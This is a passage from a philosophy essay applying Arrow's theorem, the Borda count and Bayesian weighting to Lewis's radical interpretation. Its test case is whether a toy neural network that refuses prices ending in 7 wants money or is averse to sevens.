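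A looser version would set a minimum for fit, though Lewis never proposed one. If an assignment must explain at least 95 choices out of 100, the money-seeking assignment passes and is chosen under the humanity constraint because it is the most ordinary. If the minimum is 97, the money-seeking assignment fails and the seven-averse assignment is chosen instead.

Conflicts can also arise within the principle of humanity. Two assignments may fit perfectly while one has desires that are more ordinary and the other has contents that are more natural. We then have to weigh ordinariness against naturalness.

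### Relaxing other conditions

Any one network gives us only one set of rankings, but Lewis's principles have to apply to all subjects. The rule therefore has to work for more than one set, though perhaps not for every possible set.

Philosophers of science have argued about the same condition. When scientists choose between theories, virtues such as simplicity and fit with the data play the role of voters. The main opponent on this point in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) is Michael Morreau, who argues that a theory's simplicity is essential to it, so the simpler of two theories could not have been the more complicated one, even though the two could have fit the data differently. Naturalness seems to be fixed in the same way, since lamps don't become more or less natural when we interpret another network.

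Okasha largely accepts this but points out that Arrow-style results can hold for much smaller collections of rankings. He reports a partial answer by John Weymark for the case of two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, when neither allows ties. Some rule then satisfies Arrow's other conditions, but any three candidates include at least one pair that a single criterion always decides. This is better than a full dictator, but Okasha still finds it undesirable.

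Rizza (2013), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, would give up the condition that the order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two. He argues that this condition throws away information about how many other candidates each voter places between them. The Borda count is a voting method that uses this information by giving points for each position. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, our original three assignments tie at six points each.

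We can break the tie by adding a worse version of the pattern-seeking assignment, on which the network also wants not to press at 44 cents. Suppose every voter places it just below pattern-seeking. With four points now going to first place, the totals are:

- Pattern-seeking: 4 + 2 + 3 = 9
- Lamp-matching: 1 + 3 + 4 = 8
- Money-seeking: 2 + 4 + 1 = 7
- The worse version: 3 + 1 + 2 = 6

Pattern-seeking wins because we thought of an inferior copy of it, and it is hard to believe that what a network wants could depend on that. We can't avoid the problem by listing every candidate, because there are infinitely many. The effect of the inferior copy is a good reason to want Arrow's condition here, even though one defense people sometimes give for it in elections, that it discourages dishonest voting, doesn't apply to constraints.

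### Measuring instead of ranking

A ranking shows that the seven-averse assignment fits better than the money-seeking one, but not that the difference is only four choices. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. Amartya Sen later showed that acceptable rules are possible if such comparisons make sense.

Okasha applies Sen's idea to scientific theories. If simplicity and fit are each measured on a scale with a true zero, we can ask whether switching theories raises one by a larger percentage than it lowers the other. This limited comparison doesn't require the two scales to share a unit, and it is enough to avoid Arrow's result.

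His clearest example is the Bayesian rule. It multiplies a theory's prior probability, which is how likely the theory was before the data came in, by its likelihood, which is how probable the theory makes the data. To try this on our network, suppose that any network slips on a fraction s of its inputs, independently of one another. The seven-averse assignment makes the observed behavior more probable than the money-seeking one does by a factor of

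((1 − s) / s)⁴

If s is 4 percent, the factor is 24⁴, or about 330,000. An interpreter who started out thinking money-seeking was a million times more probable would still prefer it. If s is 1 percent, the factor is 99⁴, or about 96 million, and the same interpreter would prefer the seven-averse assignment.

Knowing how often the network slips would be useful, but we can't count its slips until we know which desires it has. It has slipped four times if it desires money, and never if it is averse to sevens.

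Humanity may also be harder to measure than fit. We may be able to say that wanting to follow the whole pattern is stranger than wanting the button to match the lamp, but not how much stranger. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, list Lewis's accounts of belief and desire among the many that require us to balance several dimensions. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, a new impossibility result for dimensions with different kinds of scale, such as a measurement for one and only a ranking for another. They reply that it relies on too restrictive a view of measurement. If they are right, we may be able to combine fit with humanity, but they don't propose a particular way to do it.

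### What could set the weights

Even if we can measure everything, we still have to decide how many unexplained choices are as bad as one odd desire. Suppose we give the money-seeking assignment an oddity score of 1 and the seven-averse assignment a score of 6. We multiply each score by some weight, add a point for each choice the assignment leaves unexplained, and prefer the assignment with the lower total.

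| Weight on oddity | Money-seeking | Seven-averse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Seven-averse |
| 0.8 | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 0 + 4.8 = 4.8 | Tie |
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Money-seeking |

The result also depends on how we count failures of fit. Over all 100 inputs, a perfect money-seeker could expect to gain 1,000 cents. The four refusals cost the network 38, 28, 18 and 8 cents, or 92 altogether, so it makes the right choice 96 percent of the time but forgoes 9.2 percent of the money. If we add a point for each percent of the money lost, the money-seeking total with a weight of 1 is 10.2, and the seven-averse assignment wins after all.

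Both the 4 and the 9.2 follow from the physical facts, but those facts don't determine which to use or how much weight to give oddity.

Further physical facts can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose this is the only machine in a thousand with the quirk, and the cause is a faulty connection between its inner states and the button. Then those states are still a desire for money, as with Lewis's defective calculator, and the refusals are malfunctions. Or suppose the unit that registers the price jumps to its highest value whenever the last digit is 7. Then the network is misreading the price, and an ordinary desire for money explains everything it does. But if all machines of this kind have the quirk and nothing inside them looks like a misreading, the conflict remains.

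Lewis took his constraints from common sense, so he would also look there to decide how much each one should count. If a friend turns down a bargain at 37 cents once, we assume they weren't paying attention, but if they turn down every price ending in 7 for years, we conclude that they're superstitious. A network with fixed weights and no random step repeats its refusals every time, which counts in favor of the seven-averse assignment. But we know from experience what superstitious people are like, and we have much less to go on in deciding whether a network's fixed quirk is an aversion or just a gap in what it learned.

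The comparison with science doesn't help here. If scientists give too much weight to simplicity, they may choose a false theory, and later experiments can expose the mistake. But Lewis held that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct", so on his view there is no further truth about the network's desires that a weighting of the constraints could get right or wrong. It's therefore also unclear what it would mean for an assignment of desires to have a prior probability.

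This is a problem for uniqueness but not for Lewis's minimal materialism, which allows for indeterminacy. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* treats this as a more serious failure because it assumes there is a definite fact about what the subject believes. If the physical facts and the constraints leave open what the subject believes, they don't explain that fact. The objection has force for Karl, but we have no independent reason to think there is a definite fact about whether our network dislikes sevens.

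### Two ways of describing a tie

Arrow's conditions require a complete overall ranking, but Lewis allowed that several schemes might beat the rest while being "tied or incomparable" with one another. This fits Hattiangadi's suspicion, in an early and tentative seminar abstract, that constraints such as charity and eligibility can't be traded off because they are incomparable. We could give every constraint a veto, so that one assignment beats another only if it ranks no lower on any constraint. In the original election, each assignment ranks above each of the others on at least one constraint, so all three would survive.

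When the best schemes conflict, the cautious approach is to attribute only what they all agree on, as with the coin-collecting machines. If the money-seeking and seven-averse assignments tie, we can say that the network wants money and thinks a coin more likely when the lamp is lit, but not whether it minds paying 37 cents. If the pattern-seeking assignment also ties with them, we can no longer say that the network wants money, only that it has preferences such as pressing over not pressing at 36 cents with the lamp lit. For degrees of belief, this approach gives a range. If one scheme assigns a credence of 0.9 in a coin and another assigns 0.6, we can say only that the network thinks a coin more likely than not.

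Lewis's more daring option is to attribute to the network everything that any of the tied schemes assigns. The network then wants money and dislikes sevens. When the price is 37 cents and the lamp is lit, it also prefers pressing to not pressing and prefers not pressing to pressing.

Lewis compared this with the problem of what is true in an inconsistent story. One Sherlock Holmes story puts Dr. Watson's war wound in his shoulder, and another puts it in his leg. A cautious reader says only that Watson was wounded, while a daring reader accepts both locations but doesn't infer that he had two wounds. We would need the same restraint with the network. No value function ranks pressing above not pressing and also below it, so we can't combine everything the daring way attributes into a single assignment and calculate what the network will do.
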